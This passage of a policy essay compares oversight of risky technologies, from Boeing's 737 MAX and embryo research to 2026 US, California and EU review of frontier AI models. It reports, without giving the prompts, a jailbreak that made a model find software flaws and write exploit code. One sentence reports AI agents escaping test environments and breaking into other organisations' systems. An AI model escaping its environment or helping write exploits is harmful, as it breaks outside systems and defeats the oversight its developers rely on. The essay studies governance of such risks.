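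A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days after the shooting, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, combined with networks of surveillance cameras. This went far beyond the trial that the board had rejected. The board had learned of the announcement only shortly beforehand and had urged the company not to make it. Nine of its twelve members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

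The board had stopped a product when the company was willing to listen, but it couldn't stop an announcement that the chief executive badly wanted to make. It took a public row to stop the plan after the board's vote had failed to. Members can resign only once, though, and a company can appoint more agreeable people to replace them. Even the board's earlier success was temporary, as police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition in December 2025.

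### The Boeing 737 MAX

Like AI companies, aircraft makers can review their own products. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to its manufacturer. For the 737 MAX, Boeing paid and managed the unit of employees who checked on the FAA's behalf that parts of the design met the rules. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans early in the project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

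Regulators have good reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and flying became extremely safe during the decades when manufacturers did much of this work. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of the work itself.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018, a false reading led it to push the nose of a Lion Air jet down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines jet in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

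The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the MCAS software in a 2012 simulator test, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, and the company didn't give the FAA the test result. Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the tail's horizontal surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, and let it operate at lower speeds. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual didn't know about this change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about it.

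The committee blamed commercial pressure for much of this. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed it. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it properly. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA.

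Responding after the failure didn't work well either. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. The second crash came less than five months after the first. So even in aviation, which has compulsory reports and flight recorders, regulators can know about a fault and still act too slowly.

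In December 2020, Congress changed the law but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do the delegated work, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems that can move the aircraft without a command from the pilot. Before it delegates approval of critical features, the FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react. These changes address the specific failures with MCAS fairly well. But in February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing's arrangements still gave managers opportunities to retaliate against these employees.

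### Independence, power to stop and publication

Reviewers are much more useful when they have both independence and the power to stop a project than when they have only one. Boeing's unit had legal authority, but its members worked for managers who wanted the aircraft approved. Axon's board was willing to oppose the company but had no authority. Stanford's panel does better on both counts, because its members don't need the researchers' approval and can at least hold up the money. But Stanford has much less to lose by saying no than Boeing did, so it is unclear whether the same arrangement would survive in a company with billions of dollars at stake.

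A company could make its reviewers more independent by appointing them for fixed terms, letting them choose what to examine and having them report to the board of directors instead of the product's managers. It could also require the chief executive to explain in writing any decision to overrule them. That requirement might have helped at OpenAI, where good metrics outweighed testers' doubts about GPT-4o. These measures would not help much if reviewers lacked information. Boeing kept a crucial test result from the FAA, and a more independent reviewer would also have missed the danger without it.

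Outsiders can tell real review from ethics washing mainly by what a developer publishes. Without revealing trade secrets, a developer could report how many projects its reviewers examined, changed and refused, how often managers overruled them, and which approved projects later caused harm. The number of refusals could mislead, since a company that wanted to look strict could send its reviewers hopeless projects to refuse. Harm caused by approved projects is harder to disguise and matters more, but few organisations that review their own work publish anything about it.

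## How governments reviewed frontier AI models in 2026

In June 2026, the U.S. government created a voluntary scheme for examining frontier AI models before release. Ten days later, it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that people were already using. California and the European Union (EU) relied more on making developers assess and disclose risks themselves.

Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had let a small office in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before and after release under voluntary agreements. In May 2026, CAISI extended these agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it can't block a release.

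### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A model above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, sets the threshold and decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials.

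The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government helps to choose these partners, who get the model early so they can protect important computer systems. Public release may come later still. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

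The scheme is narrow because the threshold depends only on hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was ordinary at hacking would not be covered. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a serious flaw and the developer wants to release the model anyway.

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days for review, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The Next Web described that review as mandatory, but IAPP and PBS described it as voluntary. Trump cancelled the signing on May 21, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". If a model is replaced after nine months, a 90-day review would take up a third of the time it could have spent as its developer's newest model. But a 30-day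 review leaves less time for slow tests, so it probably catches fewer flaws.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the programme it had started with Mythos Preview. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

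The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a weakness. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He thought the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work.

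Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. The U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, almost no developer could release anything.

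Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, the shutdown did little to stop attackers, who could have used a model that was still available. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, which makes its claim easier to check than the government's.

On June 26, the government let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the second letter cited Anthropic's "significant progress" and its promise to work with the government on release standards. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

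By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, the government's need to withdraw the model is less clear.

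### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which restrict sending weapons and sensitive technology to foreigners. Nobody had used them this way before. Fable 5 is a hosted model, so its users receive answers but not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this access is probably not a "release" of technology under the rules, since users never see how the model works. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 that companies had relied on for years.

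The government's best reply is probably that access to a model may give away part of the technology. A foreign company can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. Experts can sometimes work backwards from it to the original code, but the rules still don't treat showing compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

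Another problem was that the order covered foreigners from every country, while one of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Rozenshtein still found the legal basis plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. That could justify restricting dangerous answers, but banning all foreign use would also require showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

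On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which made a ruling on the main question less likely. In July, a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Why both sides can cite the shutdown

People who favour early release can point out that thousands of hours of testing missed this jailbreak, but outside researchers reported it within three days of launch. Anthropic then switched the model off within hours and had a fix within three weeks, much faster than most medical device recalls.

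People who favour review can reply that three days would have been long enough for an attacker if the jailbreak had been dangerous. By waiting, the government also ended up cutting off a model that Anthropic had already offered to hundreds of millions of people, whereas a decision before June 9 would have disrupted almost nobody. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

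The shutdown also shows that correcting a model after release has a cost, which the decision rule ignores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each shutdown costs customers $50 million and that only one alarm in ten concerns a serious danger. A government that acts on every alarm then imposes $500 million of costs for each serious danger it stops. That is cheap if the danger is an attack on the power grid, but expensive if it is a few known software bugs. Collecting better evidence before acting would reduce false alarms but take time.

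The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

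The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. An independent body should probably do the scoring, since developers gain from low scores. The government could then match its response to the score. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues for intermediate options like this. For example, the government could have given Anthropic a few days to block the one technique, and shut the model down only if that failed.

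### A framework the public can't read

The voluntary scheme affected releases before it was finished. In June, after a request reported by DW, OpenAI agreed to give its new model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at first. In an announcement quoted by Mayer Brown, a developer, evidently OpenAI, called the limit a "short-term step" while it worked with the government on a repeatable process.

At the end of July, Hess noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) that nobody outside the talks knew how the review would work or whether it was really voluntary. On August 3, an official told CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed it with companies the next day. It still hadn't published the framework on September 10, when CBS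 News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nor had it done so by October 13, when Adam Conner listed what was still unclear in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), including which models are covered, who may see the framework, and whether developers can still share models with other governments.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. No developer legally has to join, but the government showed in June that it could make a model unavailable with a single letter, so a company asked to delay a release has good reason to agree. The argument is partly persuasive, but OpenAI may also have wanted to help, and one delayed model isn't much evidence of how the government treats a refusal. A formal licence would come with published criteria and usually a right of appeal, so developers may now face some of the delay of licensing without these protections.

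Critics also say that secrecy favours large firms. Companies that attend White House meetings can learn what the government expects, while newcomers have to ask or guess. Few small companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the disadvantage may matter more for customers than for developers. For example, a small security company that wants early access can't find out how to qualify as a trusted partner, while a large competitor may already have a covered model.

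The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. It recommends that government-funded research centres check the tests, and that the national standards agency, NIST, publish criteria for trusted partners. Agencies would still make the final decisions. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. The change seems sensible, though another round of checking would be hard to fit into 30 days.

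A White House spokeswoman quoted by IAPP defended the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The government also has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. Developers may also share unreleased models more willingly if they trust the government to keep them confidential. But these reasons don't justify hiding the timetable, the rules for choosing partners or the way to challenge a decision.

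### The task force and the bills in Congress

In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its job is to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). By October 16, the task force had begun work on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

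The task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If each developer chooses and pays its own auditors, those auditors may face the same sort of pressure that Boeing's reviewers faced.

Congress is considering firmer rules. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before the release of any advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. None of them would override stronger state laws. Such a law could supply the standards and procedure that the June order lacked, but Congress hadn't passed any of the three bills by early December.

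### California and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, but it has no power to approve or refuse a model.

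Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*. They argue that it eases what is essentially the Collingridge dilemma by producing evidence that later rules can draw on. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions, since they know most about their models, but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Otherwise, the state would mostly trust developers and only occasionally check their evidence.

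The EU has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million in California. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

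| | Which models it covers | Can the government stop a release? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. framework | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Not formally | Neither the threshold nor the framework |
| SB 53 | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | No | Developers' safety plans and a report on each new model |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties normally starting at 10²⁵ calculations | It doesn't approve models in advance, but can restrict or withdraw them | The criteria, but few test results |

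Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) also contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's public criteria. A developer can work out from the EU's computing threshold whether it has extra duties, although the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. The American test measures a dangerous ability directly, but a developer has to ask the government whether its model meets the threshold.

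On December 4, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission's powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge whether they have changed what developers do.

### What the published results show

Published results don't show how many problems government testers find, or how many of these problems developers fix before release. Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but it didn't list the weaknesses they did find or say what it changed as a result. The fix it described in most detail was the new filter, which it added after release. Britain's AI Security Institute published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, but that evaluation measured how well the model could hack, not whether testers found faults that the developer then fixed.

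Order 14409 lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers but doesn't require them to tell the public anything. The government also hasn't published a technical explanation of the June shutdown to compare with Anthropic's. Outsiders probably couldn't tell whether government testers had caught ten serious flaws this year or none. This makes it hard to estimate q, the chance that review catches a serious flaw, from the American experience so far.

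The government could reveal more without helping attackers. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, CAISI could publish what kind of flaw it was, how long testers took to find it and whether the fix delayed the release. It could also report how many models it tested without finding anything serious. People could then compare these findings with the problems that appeared after release.

### Harm before release

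A review timed to release, such as one in the last 30 days before it, starts too late to prevent harm during earlier testing or internal use. Developers test models for months, sometimes with tools and internet access, and their employees may use a model to write code or build its successor long before customers get it. During 2026, developers disclosed incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

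The existing rules cover this period unevenly. Developers can ask the U.S. government about a model that is still under development, but the order ties the government's access to the planned release. SB 53 goes further in one respect: it requires large developers to regularly send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which may make it harder for the Commission to act on the testing incidents that prompted its planned investigations.

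The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Disclosure would be especially useful if AI begins to do most AI research. A company could then make several generations of progress internally before releasing anything, and a regulator that reviewed only released models would not see that progress.

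Stricter review of releases could make this problem worse, because a developer that expects a refusal may keep using a model internally. Fewer people would be exposed to the model, but outsiders would also know less about it. Reviewers would have to check the precautions before the riskiest tests begin. Keeping a new model off outside networks, as Mark and Scher suggest, would have made the incidents of 2026 much less likely. But it would also make some tests less realistic, so developers might learn less about how the model behaves with internet access.

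## Embryo research and genetically modified crops: early oversight and public acceptance

The rules for frontier AI are too new to show whether government review earns trust, but embryo research and genetically modified (GM) crops have a longer record. Britain allows research on human embryos under an independent regulator, and only about a fifth of the public objects. GM crops, whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, also went through official review before sale in Europe, but most Europeans remain reluctant to eat them.

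### The Warnock committee

In July 1978, Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. No British law covered the technique. By November 1984, about 600 IVF babies had been born, more than 200 of them in Britain, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 23 November 1984 vol 68 cc528-44* (1984).

The press celebrated Brown's birth, but public attitudes soon became more critical, as Cavaliere (2017) explains in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. IVF left spare embryos, and people disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on them. In July 1982, the government announced an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Her committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public.

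Some people thought an embryo deserved the same protection as a person, while others saw only a cluster of cells. The committee looked for a rule that most people could accept rather than trying to settle this disagreement, and in 1984 it recommended allowing research until the 14th day after fertilisation. Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, had suggested that day because the primitive streak, an early structure from which the brain and spinal cord develop, appears then. Day 14 is also about the last point at which an embryo can split into twins. An American government report had proposed the same limit in 1979, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*.

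The limit hardly restricted research at the time, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week until 2016, when two teams reached 12 or 13 days. The committee therefore acted at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when regulation is easier, before anyone depended on longer experiments.

The report didn't calm people down. Three members of the committee refused to endorse embryo research. Of 180 organisations that commented to the government on this part of the report, 105 were broadly in favour and 75 against, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 10 December 1985 vol 88 cc607-8W* (1985). More than 4,000 individuals also wrote, nearly all of them worried. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned the research, and it failed only because it ran out of time. In April 1990, they voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. Many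 MPs missed the first vote, so turnout explains part of the change.

The sociologist Michael Mulkay studied what happened in between. According to Times Higher Education's *Fertile ground for debate* (1997), a review of his book, scientists ran a very effective campaign, newspapers mostly reported IVF favourably, and the government delayed legislation until opinion had shifted. Scientists also began calling embryos "pre-embryos" until day 14, which made the research sound less troubling. Days before the 1990 vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid an inherited disease. The committee gave MPs a compromise to support, but the campaign and the medical progress probably did at least as much to win the vote.

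Some people who write about AI admire the Warnock committee. Verity Harding, who has worked in both technology and politics, uses IVF as one of her historical examples in *AI Needs You* (2024), which argues that democratically chosen values should guide AI. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a speaker credited Warnock's team with managing "to settle public opinion on what ought to be done". That is too generous, given that embryo research was nearly banned in 1985 and the law came six years after the report. The embryo limit was also unusually easy to enforce because it was set in days, which an inspector can count. Most properties people want to regulate in an AI model are much harder to measure.

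### The embryo authority and public opinion

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 put the 14-day limit into law and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). It is a crime to create embryos outside the body or experiment on them without a licence from the HFEA. Doctors and embryo researchers can't chair the HFEA and must make up less than half of its members. The HFEA therefore has independence and the power to stop a project, both of which company reviewers often lack.

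It is harder to show that the HFEA made the public more accepting. Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026) reports a survey of more than 2,000 people in each of four countries. The charity campaigns on these issues, but the polling company Ipsos did the fieldwork.

| Country | Law on embryo research | Support it | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Allowed for 14 days | 45% | 21% |
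| Netherlands | Allowed for 14 days | 48% | 24% |
| Spain | Allowed for 14 days | 48% | 15% |
| Italy | Banned | 41% | 21% |

Opposition to embryo research is the same in Britain and Italy, and support is only four points higher in Britain. If 35 years of licensing had greatly reassured the British, the difference would probably be bigger. However, Italians might object more if the research were happening in their own hospitals.

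The 14-day limit seems popular. Among British respondents who supported the research or were neutral, 56% thought 14 days was about right, the same share as in 2022. A longer trend is difficult to establish. In 2003, about 70% of the British public accepted embryo research for serious diseases and fertility, according to Ipsos' *Seven In Ten Members Of The Public Support The Use Of Embryos*. But that question began by describing the existing law and offered no neutral answer, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that support fell.

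The compromise may soon face its first real test, because the HFEA recommended in 2024 that the government extend the limit to 28 days. Cavaliere values the limit because it is a compromise between people who will never agree. If Parliament extends it soon after scientists can reach it, opponents may conclude that it was never meant to restrain anyone.

### Mitochondrial donation

The HFEA's most thorough review before release concerned mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria produce a cell's energy and contain a little DNA of their own, about 0.054% of the total, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in it can cause severe and sometimes fatal diseases. British doctors went on to use a technique in which they fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then replace the main DNA in the donor's egg with the main DNA from the mother's egg. The child has the parents' main DNA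 and mostly the donor's mitochondria.

The review took more than a decade. HFEA's *Third scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods* (2014) and the parliamentary record give these steps:

- In 2005, the HFEA licensed laboratory research on the technique.
- In 2008, Parliament changed the law so that a later vote could permit treatment.
- In 2011, 2013 and 2014, an expert panel reviewed the evidence on safety.
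- In 2012, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published an ethical assessment, and the HFEA began public workshops, a representative survey and an open consultation.
- In 2014, the Department of Health consulted on draft rules.
- In February 2015, Parliament approved them.

The HFEA found that the public generally supported the treatment but had concerns about safety, regulation and the role of the donor. The panel found no sign that the techniques were unsafe, but it wrote in 2014 that some "critical" experiments had to be completed before doctors treated anyone.

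Opponents stressed this in the Commons debate, which Parallel Parliament (2015) reproduces. Robert Flello, a Labour MP, objected that the safety tests were unfinished and pointed to an earlier attempt in China, in which a woman conceived triplets and none survived. Jane Ellison, the health minister, replied that the panel had considered the Chinese case, and that researchers could finish the experiments after the vote because every clinic would still need a licence. Her answer was reasonable, since the HFEA could refuse a licence. Its fourth scientific review, in 2016, recommended only "cautious" use in specific circumstances, according to the HFEA's *UK's independent expert panel recommends "cautious adoption" of mitochondrial donation in treatment*. The HFEA licensed the first clinic in 2017.

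Ellison was less convincing when she denied that the treatment was genetic modification, using a definition that covered only DNA in the cell nucleus. Fiona Bruce, a Conservative MP, pointed out that, according to an HFEA consultation document, one technique "involves genetically modifying a human embryo". MPs had only 90 minutes for the debate, and approved the rules by 382 votes to 128.

Doctors in Newcastle announced the first results in July 2025. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* reports that 8 of 22 patients who began the procedure became pregnant, with eight babies born and one pregnancy ongoing. Between 0% and 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood was faulty, well below the level that usually causes disease, so the treatment seems to have worked.

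Eight children are too few to support strong conclusions about safety. If none of the eight had a particular complication, its true rate could still be as high as 31%. The long review also meant that a woman who was 38 when the panel first reported in 2011 was 44, and probably too old to benefit, when the HFEA licensed a clinic.

### Modified crops in Europe

Europe reviewed GM crops at an earlier stage of development than Britain had reviewed IVF. A 1990 EU law, passed years before the first GM food reached British shops, required official approval before anyone released a GM organism. In Britain, a committee led by John Polkinghorne, a physicist and priest, reported on the ethics of GM food as early as 1993.

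At first, shoppers seemed willing to buy GM food. In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes. It carried a clear label, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well. Later that year, American exporters began shipping GM soybeans mixed with ordinary ones. Soya was in a large share of processed food, so people who wanted to avoid the GM beans often didn't know how.

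The timing was bad for GM food because of BSE (mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease in cattle. British ministers had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. In 1990, the agriculture minister had tried to feed his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996, the government admitted that BSE had probably given people a deadly brain disease, which has since killed 178 people in Britain. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the public felt betrayed and had lost confidence in what the government told them about risk. The departments that had been wrong about beef were also telling people that GM food was safe.

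Opposition grew quickly. In 1999, British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands, including the tomato purée. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004 because several governments refused to support approvals until the rules were stricter. The new rules required companies to label GM food and trace it from farm to shop. Since 2015, individual EU countries have also been able to ban the growing of approved crops, and more than half have done so.

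Surveys by Eurobarometer, the EU's polling programme, broadly fit this history. *Revisiting GMOs* reports that 74% of people in the EU thought in 1991 that genetic research on plants was worthwhile, while only 27% supported GM food in 2005. Comparing these figures overstates the decline, since it is easier to approve of research than of food. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* reports that 86% of Europeans were reluctant about GM food in 1999, 66% in 2010 and 60% in 2019. The stricter rules may have reassured some people, but memories of BSE were also fading, and so few GM foods were on sale that people had little reason to think about them.

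People can be reluctant to eat GM food without worrying about it much. When Eurobarometer asked Europeans about their main concerns in 1999, genetic modification ranked ninth out of eleven, according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*.

### Modified crops in the United States

American regulators reviewed GM crops more lightly. The FDA decided in 1992 to treat most GM food like any other food and asked companies to consult it voluntarily before selling a new product. Other agencies checked for risks to farming and the environment. GM varieties now cover more than 90% of the land that American farmers plant with maize, soybeans and cotton.

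One of the lighter system's failures came in 2000, when a GM maize approved only for animal feed turned up in taco shells and companies recalled about 300 products. Investigators didn't confirm that the maize had made anyone ill, and Americans went on eating other GM food. The U.S. National Academies of Sciences found in 2016 that GM food on the market was no riskier to health than other food. So Europe's stricter rules probably prevented few health problems, though people there could choose whether to eat GM food.

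Wide sales of GM food in the United States don't prove that Americans approved of it or trusted it. American law didn't require a label on GM food until 2022, so millions of people bought it without knowing. The American record shows only that companies can sell a lightly reviewed product when nobody organises an effective boycott.

### The British debate of 2003

The British government sponsored a national public debate, GM Nation?, before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. An independent board ran the debate, which included hundreds of meetings, a website and feedback forms. More than 37,000 people took part, and 86% of them opposed growing the crops, according to *The politics of GM in the UK*, an account by Greenpeace, which campaigned against GM crops.

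People had chosen to take part in the debate, so they probably had stronger views than most. The polling company MORI interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people that summer (Ipsos' *GM Food*). Of these, 85% thought that scientists knew too little about long-term effects on health, but 45% expected GM crops to benefit consumers and 56% expected them to benefit developing countries. Nick Pidgeon, who led the evaluation of the debate, concluded that outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings had suggested (FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004).

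The debate doesn't seem to have earned the government much trust. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reported that many participants suspected ministers had already decided and that the debate was "only a camouflage". The more people engaged with the issue, the harder their attitudes became, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*. An Open University course describes the debate as rushed and too late. By then, companies had invested heavily and ministers were under pressure to decide. In March 2004, the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one type of GM maize. Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned the plan within weeks because of the conditions attached to the approval.

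But 79% of MORI's sample wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food. People who distrusted ministers could still imagine trusting a regulator, and the HFEA was roughly the kind they wanted.

### Asilomar

The scientists who developed genetic modification tried to oversee it from the start. In 1974, leading researchers agreed to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

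Scientists agreed to match the precautions to the danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and scientists would not yet attempt the most dangerous ones, such as copying genes from deadly microbes. The U.S. government based official rules on this agreement in 1976 and began relaxing them within three years, as experience suggested the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. This approach handled an uncertain danger well because the precautions were easy to reverse.

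The Asilomar conference did less to address what the public might want. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), by one of the four participants who weren't scientists, reports that many of the original leaders met again 25 years later and agreed that the conference had succeeded only because its organisers had limited it to safety. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, argues that this success may have made it harder for scientists to take wider public concerns seriously, according to *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025).

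In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a panel of residents, who questioned experts for months and then recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. This suggests that scientists had less to fear from consulting the public than many of them thought.

Later objections to GM food went beyond the safety questions discussed at Asilomar. *Swedish consumers´ attitudes and values to genetic modification and conventional plant breeding* reports that Europeans worry about safety, but also see no benefit in GM food and find it unnatural. Making laboratories safer could not resolve the last two objections.

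### Why people accepted one technology more than the other

Early oversight poorly explains why the public accepted embryo research more readily than GM crops. Parliament regulated IVF twelve years after the first birth, while the EU had rules for GM crops before the first sale. A stronger argument is that the kind of oversight mattered. The Warnock committee openly discussed the ethics of embryo research, whereas European reviews of GM crops were mostly about safety. Britain's early inquiry into the ethics of GM food is some evidence against this, though few people had heard of it.

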